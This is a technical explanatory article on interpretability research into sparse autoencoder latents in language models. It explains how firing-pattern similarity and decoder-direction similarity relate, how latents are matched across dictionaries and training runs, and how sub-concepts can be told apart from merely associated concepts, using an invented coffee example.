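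We can still detect the relation between the two latents by comparing each with a single coffee latent from another dictionary. Suvorikova and colleagues show that, if the two narrower latents divide the single latent's firings between them and all three write the same direction, each one's activation similarity with the single latent is the square root of its share of E[z²]. If recipes account for 64% of E[z²] and reviews for 36%, the similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, even though the two narrower latents have a similarity of 0 with each other.

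### How networks arrange features that occur together

In the examples so far, the directions g_1 and g_2 were given. A real network learns them during training, and how often features occur together also affects which directions it learns.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) gave an early account of this, using small networks trained to pass many features through a few dimensions and then recover them. When there was enough room, the networks placed correlated features, which tend to fire together, at right angles. With less room, the networks placed these features close together, and with still less they kept only the sum of the two features and lost the difference. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, where a ReLU could remove the interference.

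Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied more realistic correlations. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia, and trained autoencoders to compress these lists. If w_i is the direction for word i and f_i is 1 when the word is present, the autoencoder reconstructs the word as

f̂_i = ReLU(‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i)

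where the sum runs over all the other words. The sum is the interference. When "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, the presence of "December" raises the reconstruction of "Christmas". This helps if "Christmas" is there too. If it isn't, a negative b_i and the ReLU can suppress the false alarm.

How well the autoencoder reconstructs a word can depend heavily on the surrounding words. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the autoencoder hardly reconstructed it at all. In real passages, the autoencoder explained more than half of the variation in whether "Beatles" was present, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation passages containing the word.

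Whether correlated features get similar directions depends on how many dimensions are available. Prieto and colleagues showed this with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a ring. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the autoencoder arranged the features in a circle that followed the correlations. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with 12, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to the others. In the Wikipedia autoencoders, words formed clear clusters by meaning at 200 dimensions and weaker ones at 800. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, brought the clusters back. Keeping d features apart takes a total squared weight of about d, whereas projecting them onto m shared dimensions takes only m.

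"December" and "Christmas" are associated but not synonymous, so similar directions are not conclusive evidence of shared meaning, especially in a model with limited capacity. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, because the autoencoders received all the words of a long passage at once, while a language model has a separate activation vector for each token. Prieto and colleagues also used the same weights for encoding and decoding, and leave more realistic settings for future work.

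Correlations also affect how reproducible an arrangement is. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the cosines between class directions across ten toy networks trained on the same kind of data. The average correlation between two networks' cosines was 0.17 to 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.25 to 0.47 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.80 to 0.92 when the correlations were global. Without correlations, features that ended up close together in one network were often far apart in another, so a moderate cosine between two directions may just be an accident of the training run.

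Similar directions can also arise without any joint occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the relative position of two US cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once in the data, so nearby cities occurred together no more often than distant ones, and there were no correlations for the network to use. It still learned directions for the cities' coordinates, and a linear readout fitted to some cities predicted the positions of others with an R² of 0.98. Nearby cities have similar values along these directions because the task depends on where they are.

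## How well do firing patterns and directions agree in trained dictionaries?

The constructions of Suvorikova and colleagues show that latents can have similar firing patterns without having similar directions, but in trained dictionaries the two kinds of similarity might still tend to occur together. Most of the evidence comes from work on a different question, which is whether latents in one dictionary have counterparts in another trained on the same layer. To identify counterparts, some researchers have compared firing patterns, others have compared directions, and a few have compared both.

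### Dictionaries of different widths

Bricken and colleagues matched latents by activation similarity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) preferred decoder cosine because it takes less compute and captures what a latent adds to the reconstruction. They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small. For each latent in a wider dictionary, they found the latent in a narrower one with the highest decoder cosine. They called the wider dictionary's latent novel if this cosine was below 0.7.

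*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post by Bussmann and Leask on the same experiments, gives an example of each outcome. One latent in the 1,536-latent dictionary has a decoder cosine of 0.99 with a latent in the 768-latent dictionary. Both fire strongly on the word "with" and promote similar next tokens. Another latent, for "make sure", has no counterpart in the smaller dictionary. Its nearest neighbour there is a latent for words such as "suggest" and "note", with a cosine of 0.35.

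They tested the matches by adding each of the 1,536 latents to the narrower dictionary, one at a time. If the narrower dictionary already represents a feature, a second copy should make the reconstruction overshoot and increase the error. Of the 657 latents whose best match had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or less, 628 reduced the error, so a low cosine was a reliable sign that the narrower dictionary lacked something. A high cosine was a less reliable sign of redundancy, because of the 879 latents above 0.7, 598 increased the error but 281 reduced it. Some of these 281 may have carried new information, while others may have been copies that compensated for the L1 penalty, which tends to make activations too small.

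Leask and colleagues then checked how well decoder cosine tracks activation similarity between these two dictionaries. Among pairs with a cosine above 0.5, the coefficient of determination was 0.87, so one measure accounts for 87% of the variance in the other. We would expect this if both dictionaries had learned many of the same features. Two latents that detect and write the same feature score high on both measures, and both scores fall as the features become less alike.

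However, we can learn little from this result about latents that fire together but have a low cosine, because the calculation leaves them out. The two dictionaries form about 1.18 million pairs. If a thousand of them, like coffee and morning, nearly always fired together but wrote perpendicular directions, the coefficient would still be 0.87. To find out how often latents that fire together write different directions, we would have to select pairs by activation similarity and then check their cosines.

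The agreement may also not carry over to pairs within one dictionary. Latents in different dictionaries don't compete, so two copies of a coffee latent can both fire on every mention of coffee, but sparsity pressure discourages this within one dictionary. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.8 might therefore have a high activation similarity if they come from different dictionaries, but a similarity near zero if they come from the same one.

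It is also unclear whether the agreement would hold for a larger difference in width. If a latent splits evenly into n narrower ones, its activation similarity with each is 1/√n. A split in two, which doubling the width might produce, still gives 0.71. But an author reply to a comment on the post describes a weekday latent in the 768-latent dictionary that splits into latents for the individual days in a dictionary 64 times as wide. The weekday direction seems to lie close to the average of the day directions. If it were the average of seven day directions with pairwise cosines of 0.5, and the days were equally frequent, the weekday latent would have a decoder cosine of 0.76 with each day latent but an activation similarity of only 0.38.

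Latents for combined concepts cause a similar problem at the threshold. If the directions for morning and coffee are perpendicular, a latent for morning coffee that points halfway between them has a cosine of 0.707 with each, just enough to count as a match for both. If a tenth of all mentions of coffee were about morning coffee, this latent's activation similarity with a general coffee latent would be about 0.32, so the two would match by direction without being synonyms. Leask and colleagues found latents in wider dictionaries that have high cosines with several latents in a narrower one, and they interpret these latents as combinations.

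The same threshold can also mean different things in different models. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 for GPT-2 Small and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B after exploring the data.

Another option is to compare encoder rows, but Bussmann and Leask cite an argument against it by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. An encoder row has to both detect its own feature and limit interference from others, while the decoder direction defines what the latent does downstream. Nanda had also found an extreme mismatch in early work on sparse autoencoders, where a cluster of rarely firing latents had nearly the same encoder direction but different decoder directions. If latents share an encoder direction, only their thresholds can make them fire on different inputs, so each fires on a subset of the inputs of any latent with a lower threshold. If their thresholds are also similar, they fire on nearly the same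 inputs even though their decoder directions differ.

### Dictionaries from different training runs

Two dictionaries of the same width can differ because they were trained from different seeds, the numbers that determine their initial random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed. They trained TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

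They then matched the latents in the two dictionaries one to one, choosing the matching with the highest average cosine, once for the encoder rows and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings paired the same two latents and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%.

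A latent's encoder row detects its feature, so comparing the encoder and decoder pairings gives a rough check on whether detection and writing agree. The check is rough because firing also depends on the threshold, the inputs and, in a TopK dictionary, the other latents. Detection and writing mostly agreed, and encoder and decoder cosines were strongly correlated. The average cosine was 0.72 where the two pairings chose the same partner and 0.33 where they chose different partners. A latent with a close counterpart in another run therefore tends to resemble it in both encoder and decoder.

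Synonymous latents could distort a one-to-one pairing. If one dictionary has two coffee latents and the other has one, one of the two will be paired with an unrelated latent. Paulo and Belrose also matched each latent to its nearest neighbour, allowing several latents to have the same match. The fraction of latents counted as shared hardly changed, so forcing duplicates into one-to-one pairs cannot explain many of the failed matches.

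Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Using this label, a language model judge correctly predicted whether the latent was active in 86.5% of passages. Its assigned partner had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and a vague label about characters inside longer words. Across nine seeds, about 35% of latents appeared in only one dictionary. The other dictionaries may still have represented some of the same information across several latents, which pairing single latents cannot detect.

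Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, report a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK dictionaries, which looks much better than 42%. Their score is the average size of the decoder cosines under the best one-to-one pairing:

consistency = (1/m) Σ |d_j · d′_π(j)|

Here d′ denotes directions in the other dictionary, and π(j) is the partner of latent j. The average cosine can be 0.80 even when the shared fraction is much lower. For example, if half the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and half had 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but only half the pairs would pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also ignored the encoder, used dictionaries half as wide on a different part of Pythia-160M, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency for each design.

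The formula takes the absolute value of the cosine, so two latents with exactly opposite directions count as a perfect match. This is harmless if activations can be negative, but in the dictionaries described here they cannot, so the two latents have opposite effects on the reconstruction.

The studies differ on which designs are most consistent. In GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty than between TopK dictionaries. Song and colleagues found that TopK designs scored highest in Pythia-160M, while the standard L1 design had a long tail of rare latents that matched poorly. The studies used different models, settings and scores, so neither result refutes the other.

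Both studies found that rare latents match worse. In a TopK dictionary, Song and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.51 for latents that fire at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for those that fire more than 26,700 times. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest latents usually had no counterpart, although matching did not improve steadily with firing frequency. Very specific concepts are often rare, so a failed match for a rare latent is weaker evidence that a dictionary lacks the concept than a failed match for a common one.

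Song and colleagues also tested whether latents with more similar directions have more similar meanings. They generated a label for each latent in a pair and had a language model rate the similarity of the two labels from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.7 for cosines of 0.07 to 0.11 and 8.3 for cosines above 0.58. If the labels describe when latents fire, as automatic labels usually do, this is indirect evidence that firing and direction agree between runs. As with the GPT-2 result, however, the latents were paired by direction, so we can't tell how many latents with similar labels have a low cosine. The ratings also cover only 20 pairs in each range, and broad labels can make different latents look alike.

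Song and colleagues show how duplicates affect such scores in an experiment with artificial data. They generated the data from 80 known features and trained dictionaries of 160 latents. The best one-to-one pairing between latents and true features had an average cosine of 0.95, but the average between two dictionaries was only 0.77. They explain that several latents can match the same true feature about equally well, so different runs end up with different selections. The gap also arises partly because the comparison with the true features uses only the 80 best latents, while the comparison between runs includes all 160. A low consistency score can therefore result from surplus latents, even when each dictionary has learned all the features.

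### The same latents, scored both ways

Suvorikova and colleagues compared firing patterns and directions without using either to select the pairs. They trained five TopK dictionaries of 64 latents each, with different seeds, on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories. They then scored all ten pairs of dictionaries by decoder cosine and by activation similarity, using stories about family and stories about animals.

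| Agreement between runs | Decoder cosine | Activation similarity, family | Activation similarity, animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average under the best one-to-one pairing | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Average with the nearest neighbour | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Latents whose nearest neighbour reaches 0.7 | 1% | 29% | 31% |

Matching these dictionaries by firing finds counterparts for nearly a third of the latents, while matching them by direction finds almost none. Part of the difference comes from the measures' different baselines. With 16 of 64 latents active on each token, the average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens. Two unrelated latents that each fire on a random quarter of tokens at constant strength have an activation similarity of 0.25, while two random directions have an average cosine of 0. Pearson correlation removes this chance overlap and lowers the average similarity under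 the best pairing from 0.57 to 0.48, which is still higher than the average decoder cosine.

The remaining difference suggests that latents from different runs can detect similar inputs but divide the reconstruction differently. For example, one run might have separate latents for coffee and morning, while another has a merged latent for both and other latents that correct it. If the two concepts usually occur together, the coffee latent and the merged latent have a high activation similarity but a decoder cosine of only about 0.71. But these dictionaries are no wider than the activation vector and have far fewer latents than those used in practice, so the 1% and 30% are not reliable estimates for larger dictionaries.

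A threshold also forces a yes-or-no answer where one latent may correspond partly to several others. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore treat matching as a transport problem. Each latent has a mass equal to its share of its dictionary's total energy, where the energy of latent j is E[h_j²]. A transport plan moves all the mass of one dictionary onto the latents of the other, so that each receives exactly its own mass. Moving one unit of mass from latent j to latent k costs

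c_jk = 2(1 − activation similarity of j and k)

The method chooses the plan with the lowest total cost, with an added term that spreads the mass over more targets. In the earlier example, another dictionary divides a coffee latent's firings between a recipe latent (64% of the energy) and a café review latent. The plan for these three latents sends 64% of the coffee latent's mass to the recipe latent and the rest to the review latent. A one-to-one pairing would have to leave out either the recipe latent or the review latent.

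In the TinyStories dictionaries, latent 21 from one run and latent 13 from another both have "mom", "dad" and "my" among their top tokens. On the family stories, the plan sends 98.75% of latent 21's mass to latent 13. This makes up only 54.76% of latent 13's mass, which is about 1.8 times as large as latent 21's, and the rest comes from other latents. Latent 13 is also less specific to family words, which account for 54% of its energy and 81% of latent 21's. Replacing latent 21 with latent 13 would therefore probably add contributions on other words, even though their top tokens suggest that they are synonyms.

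The 98.75% is the share of latent 21's mass that the plan sends to the other latent, not the share of tokens on which the two fire alike. The plan has to send all of latent 21's mass somewhere, so a large share can go to a latent that is only the best available match. The shares also depend on the texts and on how strongly the added term spreads the mass. Suvorikova and colleagues caution that transported shares do not establish that latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the model's output.

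They repeated the comparison on three larger models, including GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of 3,072 and 6,144 latents. In each dictionary, between 2 and 16 latents carried about half the energy, and many of them fired on punctuation and function words. These latents accounted for only 16–29% of the transport cost. The weakest latents, which together carried about 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40%. This resembles the finding that rare latents match poorly by direction, although a latent's energy depends on how strongly it fires as well as how often.

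Choosing different texts changed the results less consistently. In TinyStories-1M, the dictionaries disagreed more on family stories than on animal stories, by 2.6% of the average transport cost. In the larger models, a comparison of ten seeds at a width of 3,072 showed no clear difference. The overall difference can be small even when individual latents change more, because some latents match better on one topic while others match worse.

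### Inside one dictionary

Synonyms and associated concepts within a single dictionary need a different test, because the latents there jointly reconstruct the same activations. Li and colleagues examined a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They counted how often latents fired together in 256-token blocks, using up to four blocks from each of 50,000 documents. They then grouped latents that tended to fire together into what they call lobes, by analogy with the brain. Separately, they grouped the latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.

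With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe mostly divided into one for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. The code-and-maths lobe appeared with all five co-occurrence measures tested, but lobes based on phi corresponded best to the decoder directions.

Li and colleagues measured how well the lobes match the decoder groups in two ways. First, they computed the adjusted mutual information between the two groupings, which is 0 on average for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. The result was 954 standard deviations above the average they got after shuffling the decoder group labels. Second, they trained a simple linear classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction, and it did better than classifiers trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

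These figures rule out chance, but they do not measure the size of the overlap, which Li and colleagues show only in a chart. With so many latents, chance agreement varies very little, so even a modest overlap can be many standard deviations above it. Suppose both methods divided 16,384 latents into halves, and 64% of the latents fell into matching halves, compared with 50% by chance. The adjusted mutual information would be only about 0.06, but more than 900 standard deviations above chance.

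Even a perfect overlap would not show that the members of a lobe were synonyms. Latents for closing brackets, loop variables and integral signs can all fire within the same 256 tokens of technical text while representing different things. The lobe's members may share only the kind of document in which they fire, as with coffee and morning in lifestyle articles. Synonymy is also an unlikely explanation because there are so many pairs. Half of the dictionary is about 8,000 latents, which form about 32 million pairs. If each latent had exactly one synonym in the lobe, only about one pair in 8,000 would be synonymous.

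The classifier can also succeed when the directions within a lobe aren't close to one another. Suppose every code latent's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with some common axis, every English latent's has a cosine of −0.3, and the directions are otherwise perpendicular. A linear classifier could separate the two lobes perfectly, although any two code latents would have a decoder cosine of only 0.09.

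Li and colleagues also compared individual latents, calculating phi between each latent and its nearest neighbours by decoder cosine, again over blocks of 256 tokens. Pairs with more similar directions tended to have higher phi than randomly chosen pairs. This relation between direction and co-occurrence was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12. Many latents in early layers respond to a single token, and the latents for two words with similar meanings may have similar directions even if the words do not often appear in the same passage.

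## How can a sub-concept be told from an associated concept?

Espresso and morning both appear with coffee more often than by chance, but only espresso is a kind of coffee. To tell the two relations apart, we need to look at cases where one concept appears without the other.

### One-way inclusion

A broader concept often appears without its sub-concept, but never the reverse. Associated concepts each appear without the other.

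The table gives conditional firing rates for an invented sample of 100,000 sentences, of which 2,000 are about coffee, 200 about espresso and 5,000 about the morning. In this example, each concept has a perfect latent, which fires somewhere in a sentence exactly when the sentence contains the concept.

| Among sentences where this latent fires | Coffee latent fires | Espresso latent fires | Morning latent fires |
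|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Espresso | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Morning | 0.08 | 0.006 | 1 |
| Any sentence (base rate) | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

Coffee and morning appear together in 400 sentences, four times as many as expected by chance. But 1,600 sentences mention coffee without morning, and 4,600 mention morning without coffee. Coffee and espresso have exceptions in only one direction, since 1,800 sentences mention coffee without espresso but none mention espresso without coffee.

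Real latents rarely reach a rate of exactly 1. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a latent in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". In a passage about a café, it fired on "espresso" but not on "ristretto", a short espresso. Associated concepts can also have rates close to 1. Perhaps 95% of sentences about baristas mention coffee. If a coffee latent misses one espresso sentence in ten because it responds less reliably to the names of drinks than to the word "coffee", it may fire more consistently with the barista latent than with the espresso latent.

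Reading the examples where only one of the two latents fires helps to tell a sub-concept from an associated concept. When the espresso latent fires without the coffee latent, the sentence is still about coffee, so the coffee latent should have fired too. But the barista latent can fire alone on a sentence about a barista pouring tea or going on strike, where the coffee latent should be inactive.

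Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, define hierarchy without using frequencies. They assign each attribute the set of words that have it, and call one attribute subordinate to another if its set lies entirely inside the other's. Mammal is subordinate to animal, for example, because every word for a mammal, such as "dog", is also a word for an animal. They contrast this with pairs of concepts that we can vary freely, such as the language of a sentence and the sex of its subject. Coffee and morning can also vary freely, because we can move the coffee to the evening or replace it with tea. Espresso, however, is a sub-concept of coffee, because nothing can be espresso without being coffee. So if a combination such as coffee without morning is missing from the corpus, we can try to write a sentence that contains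 it. If the sentence makes sense, the concepts are at most associated.

### Selectivity and near misses

Selectivity measures how strongly a latent prefers its concept to related ones. We can calculate it from firing rates:

selectivity = P(latent fires | concept present) − P(latent fires | near miss)

A near miss is an input that lacks the concept but resembles inputs that have it. Selectivity can be measured as a latent's firing rate on its concept minus its firing rate on near misses, or as the same difference in average activation. The activations should ideally be divided by the latent's average on its concept, so that latents with different scales are comparable. The two measures can disagree. For example, if a coffee latent always fires with strength 8 on coffee and strength 1 on tea, its selectivity against tea is 0 by firing rate but 0.875 by normalized strength.

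The choice of near misses strongly affects a latent's measured selectivity. The next table shows each latent's selectivity for coffee in the invented sample, first against random sentences without coffee and then against morning sentences without coffee.

| Latent | Rate on coffee sentences | Selectivity against random sentences | Selectivity against morning sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1 | 1 | 1 |
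| Espresso | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Morning | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.80 |

The morning latent appears to detect coffee better than the espresso latent when both are tested against random sentences. Random sentences seldom mention the morning, so the morning latent is rarely active on them, and its association with coffee is enough to give it a positive score. The second set of near misses contains the associated word without the concept, so it shows that the morning latent is only associated with coffee. The espresso latent's score stays positive because it never fires outside the concept, and low because it fires on only a small part of it.

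To separate the coffee latent from a latent for hot drinks, the near misses for coffee must also include sentences about tea. Similarly, testing a latent for espresso requires sentences about filter coffee. The coffee latent fires on both drinks, so its selectivity for espresso against filter coffee is 0, while the espresso latent's is 1.

Some near misses are hard to anticipate from a label. Ronge and colleagues found a latent in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" that also fires on "coffin", apparently because it responds to the letters "coff". Another latent, whose label is about drinks, particularly wine and coffee, fires after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank". It fires on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" alone. A list of near misses drawn only from words associated with coffee, such as "morning", would omit "coffin", which shares some of its letters, and "poison",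 which can follow the same phrases.

The unit of text we count by also matters. A third latent fires on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". This latent is selective for coffee if we count by phrase, but its activation on "Africa" would look like a false alarm if we counted by word. Words split into several tokens cause a related problem. All the coffee latents that Ronge and colleagues found to be active on "cappuccino" fired only on the token "app", so a test that recorded activations on the last token of each word would have missed them all.

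### Five coffee latents that their labels could not separate

In layer 18 of the same model, five latents in a dictionary of about 32,000 have labels related to coffee. The labels cover mentions of coffee, coffee-related experiences, cafés and coffee culture, the cultural significance of coffee, and drinks such as wine and coffee. If these labels describe real differences, each latent should respond most strongly to words that fit its own label.

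Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases for each latent. For example, the café latent's set included "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar", and the drinks latent's set included "Pinot Noir" and "Cold brew". They scaled each latent's activations by its maximum, normalised them within each set of words, and added them up. Only the café latent had its highest total on its own words. The latent for cultural significance had a total of 1.09 on its own words and 1.69 on the words for general mentions of coffee. The general latent had a total of 4.16 on the cultural words, nearly four times the cultural latent's total.

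Ronge and colleagues take this as a sign that the five latents may belong to one semantic cluster that has split. But the test doesn't show that the latents are interchangeable, because the words came from the labels. The same result would appear if the latents were clearly different and the labels described them badly. Some evidence supports this second explanation. The drinks latent depends on the preceding words and doesn't fire on "coffee" alone, while the general latent fires on "coffee" in any context. Swapping one for the other would change the reconstruction of "cup of poison" and of the isolated word "coffee". Testing a list of isolated words can't reveal differences that depend on the surrounding phrase.

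Ronge and colleagues got a clearer result for the general latent alone. They wrote sentences at four levels of relatedness to coffee, ranging from theoretical physics to people chatting in bistros before work to someone sipping a cappuccino. The bistro sentence is associated with coffee only through its setting, since no one in it drinks any. The latent's maximum activation rose at each level, as did its average over the tokens where it fired, which measures how strongly it fires rather than how often.

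### Scoring latents against labelled attributes

People can also label the concepts first and then look for latents that match. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, do this for models that process images. For each attribute, such as a striped belly on a bird, human annotations record which images have it. They compare this list with the images on which a latent fires, using the F1 score:

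F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of images where the latent fires and the attribute is present, FP is the number where only the latent fires, and FN is the number where only the attribute is present.

In the invented coffee sample, the espresso latent has an F1 of 0.18 for coffee and the morning latent has an F1 of 0.11. Both scores are low and fairly close, but the latents make very different errors. The espresso latent fires only on sentences about coffee (precision 1) but finds just a tenth of them (recall 0.10). The morning latent finds a fifth of the coffee sentences (recall 0.20), but only 8% of the sentences it fires on are about coffee (precision 0.08). Reporting precision and recall separately distinguishes a latent that covers part of a concept from one that fires on something associated with it.

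A dictionary might have latents for espresso, filter coffee and instant coffee but none for coffee in general. Klotz and colleagues therefore also match each attribute to a set of latents. Their procedure picks the latent that best matches the annotations, removes the images it accounts for, and picks the latent that best matches the rest. It repeats this until adding another latent no longer improves the F1 of the set, which counts as active when any member is active. They suggest giving precision more weight than recall when choosing latents, because other members of the set can make up for one latent's low recall. The sets consistently scored higher than the best single latents.

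This procedure could still add the barista latent to the set for coffee, since its precision is 95%. Klotz and colleagues warn that a latent can match an attribute because of co-occurrence or background cues. They test for this with pairs of synthetic images that differ in a single attribute, such as a bird whose belly changes from solid to striped. For each pair, they calculate

δ = (1 if any matched latent fires after the change, otherwise 0) − (1 if any fired before it, otherwise 0)

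The result should be +1 for an added attribute and −1 for a removed one. A latent that responds to the background instead would stay on or stay off in both images and give 0. The same idea works in text. If we change only "coffee" to "tea" in a sentence about a barista, a coffee latent should turn off and a barista latent should stay on.

Dictionaries with better matches also tended to respond better to the changes. But wider dictionaries tended to respond more weakly even though their matches improved, so Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate widths. A wider dictionary should match somewhat better simply because it offers more candidates, so they subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. These results come from the vision models CLIP and DINOv2 and may not hold for language models, but they are a good reason not to treat a match with annotations as proof of what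 a feature means.

### Splitting

Many sub-concept latents arise when a general latent splits in a wider dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a clear example in base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. Their dictionary of 4,096 latents had three, which together seemed to cover the same tokens.

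One of the three latents preferred letters and another preferred digits. Both promoted mostly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave digits much lower scores. This makes sense because adjacent digits form a single token, so a token of digits is normally followed by something else. The third latent's rule was not obvious at first, but it turned out to prefer base64 strings that encode ordinary text. One clue was its response to a token that stands for six spaces in a row. Each latent responded to a different property of the strings, so the three were not redundant copies, though a quick look might have suggested they were.

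More specific latents can also differ from broader ones in their effects. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose promoted general terms such as "denominator" and "theorem". A larger dictionary had a version specific to machine learning, which promoted "dataset" and "classifier". We would expect this of sub-concepts, since exchanging the latents would keep the broad topic but change the predictions. However, the latents did not form a simple tree across dictionaries, because some merged as others split.

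The square-root rule that Suvorikova and colleagues derived, which gave 0.8 and 0.6 for the recipe and café review latents, applies to any such split. Let m = E[z²] be the general latent's energy and m_i the part of it on the inputs where the narrower latent i fires. If both latents fire with the same strength z on those inputs, the product of their activations is z² there and 0 elsewhere, so

activation similarity = m_i / √(m · m_i) = √(m_i / m)

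A latent with a quarter of the general latent's energy has a similarity of 0.5 with it, and one with a hundredth has a similarity of 0.1. If espresso makes up a tenth of coffee mentions and all mentions activate the latents equally strongly, the espresso latent has a similarity of 0.32 with the general coffee latent. If espresso mentions activate the latents twice as strongly as the rest, the espresso latent has 31% of the energy and the similarity rises to 0.55.

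Two associated latents can have the same score. If they fire equally often, always with the same strength, and share half of their inputs, their activation similarity is also 0.5. A similarity of 0.5 is therefore evidence of a quarter share only if we have already established that one latent fires only on inputs where the other fires too.

Bricken and colleagues traced splits with a different measure. They computed the cosine between two latents' activations over the tokens where the first latent fires, then over the tokens where the second fires, and kept the larger value. Under the assumptions above, this gives 1 for any narrower latent, however small its share, because the two latents have identical activations wherever the narrower one fires. If each latent fires with constant strength, the measure equals the square root of the larger conditional probability.

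They linked two latents when this value exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose to keep the graph readable. For latents of constant strength, that corresponds to a conditional probability of only 0.16. In the invented sample, coffee and morning have a value of √0.20, or 0.45, so they would be linked too. The measure finds splits that activation similarity would miss, but at this threshold it also links latents whose concepts are only associated.

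### Families of latents

General and specific latents can also exist side by side in one dictionary. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for families of such latents in dictionaries trained on embeddings of the abstracts of about 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers. Each embedding is a single vector for a whole abstract, so two latents fire together here if they are active on the same abstract.

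O'Neill and colleagues included only latents whose labels predicted their activity well. Their method divides the number of abstracts on which two latents both fire by the number on which one of them fires. This gives a conditional probability, and values below 0.1 are discarded. The method then keeps the strongest links that connect the latents without forming loops, and points each link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one. This produces trees with a general parent at the top and more specific children below. To find overlapping families, the method removes the parents and repeats the process.

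The families typically had five to seven members. In the astrophysics dictionaries, children fired with their parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with one another. In the computer science dictionaries, the ratio was 1.2 to 3.5. A high ratio is consistent with a topic and its subtopics, since an abstract about one kind of star usually isn't about another, but it can also arise because the parent fires more often than its children. If a parent fires on 20% of abstracts and each child fires on 2%, all independently, a child will fire with its parent ten times as often as with another child. These links would also pass the threshold of 0.1, because the parent would fire on 20% of any child's abstracts by chance.

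Other checks give the families more support. Members of a family fired together about 2 to 8 times as much as latents from different families, although the method had chosen the families because their members fired together. In another prediction test, a language model's single description of a whole family identified the activating abstracts fairly well, with median F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.86. This suggests that the members share a topic, but it doesn't establish that the children are kinds of the parent.

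The coffee sample shows how an associated concept could end up in a family of sub-concepts. If each link is the larger of the two conditional probabilities, it is 1 for coffee and espresso, 0.20 for coffee and morning, and 0.15 for espresso and morning. The method would keep the first two links. Morning is the most frequent of the three, so the tree would run from morning to coffee to espresso, wrongly making coffee a sub-concept of morning. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would remove this error, but it would also remove real sub-concepts whose general latent is unreliable. Such families are most useful as lists of candidates for a test with near misses.

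### What hierarchy does to directions

A latent has a direction as well as a firing pattern, and the directions of general and specific concepts may also be related. Park and colleagues derive one such relation for the last step of a language model, which scores each possible next token y by taking the dot product of the model's final vector with the token's output vector g(y). Before comparing directions, they whiten the output vectors, which means transforming them so that their variance is equal in every direction.

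A vector v for the concept "animal" should raise the probability of animal words when we add it to the final vector, without changing the odds between one animal and another. Adding v changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by v · g(dog) − v · g(cat). This must be 0, so every animal word has the same dot product with v. Words for other things have a dot product of 0. Park and colleagues scale v so that animal words project onto it at exactly its own length, and they prove that the vectors for narrower concepts, such as mammal, do so too. For coffee and espresso, this means

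v_espresso = v_coffee + u, where v_coffee · u = 0

The specific vector is the general vector plus a perpendicular offset u that contains whatever distinguishes espresso from other coffee. The cosine between the two concepts depends only on the lengths of the two parts:

cosine = ‖v_coffee‖ / √(‖v_coffee‖² + ‖u‖²)

If the general vector and the offset are equally long, the cosine between the concept and its sub-concept is 0.71. If the offset is a third as long as the general vector, the cosine is 0.95, and if it is three times as long, the cosine is 0.32. Even in this idealised geometry, hierarchy does not imply any particular cosine.

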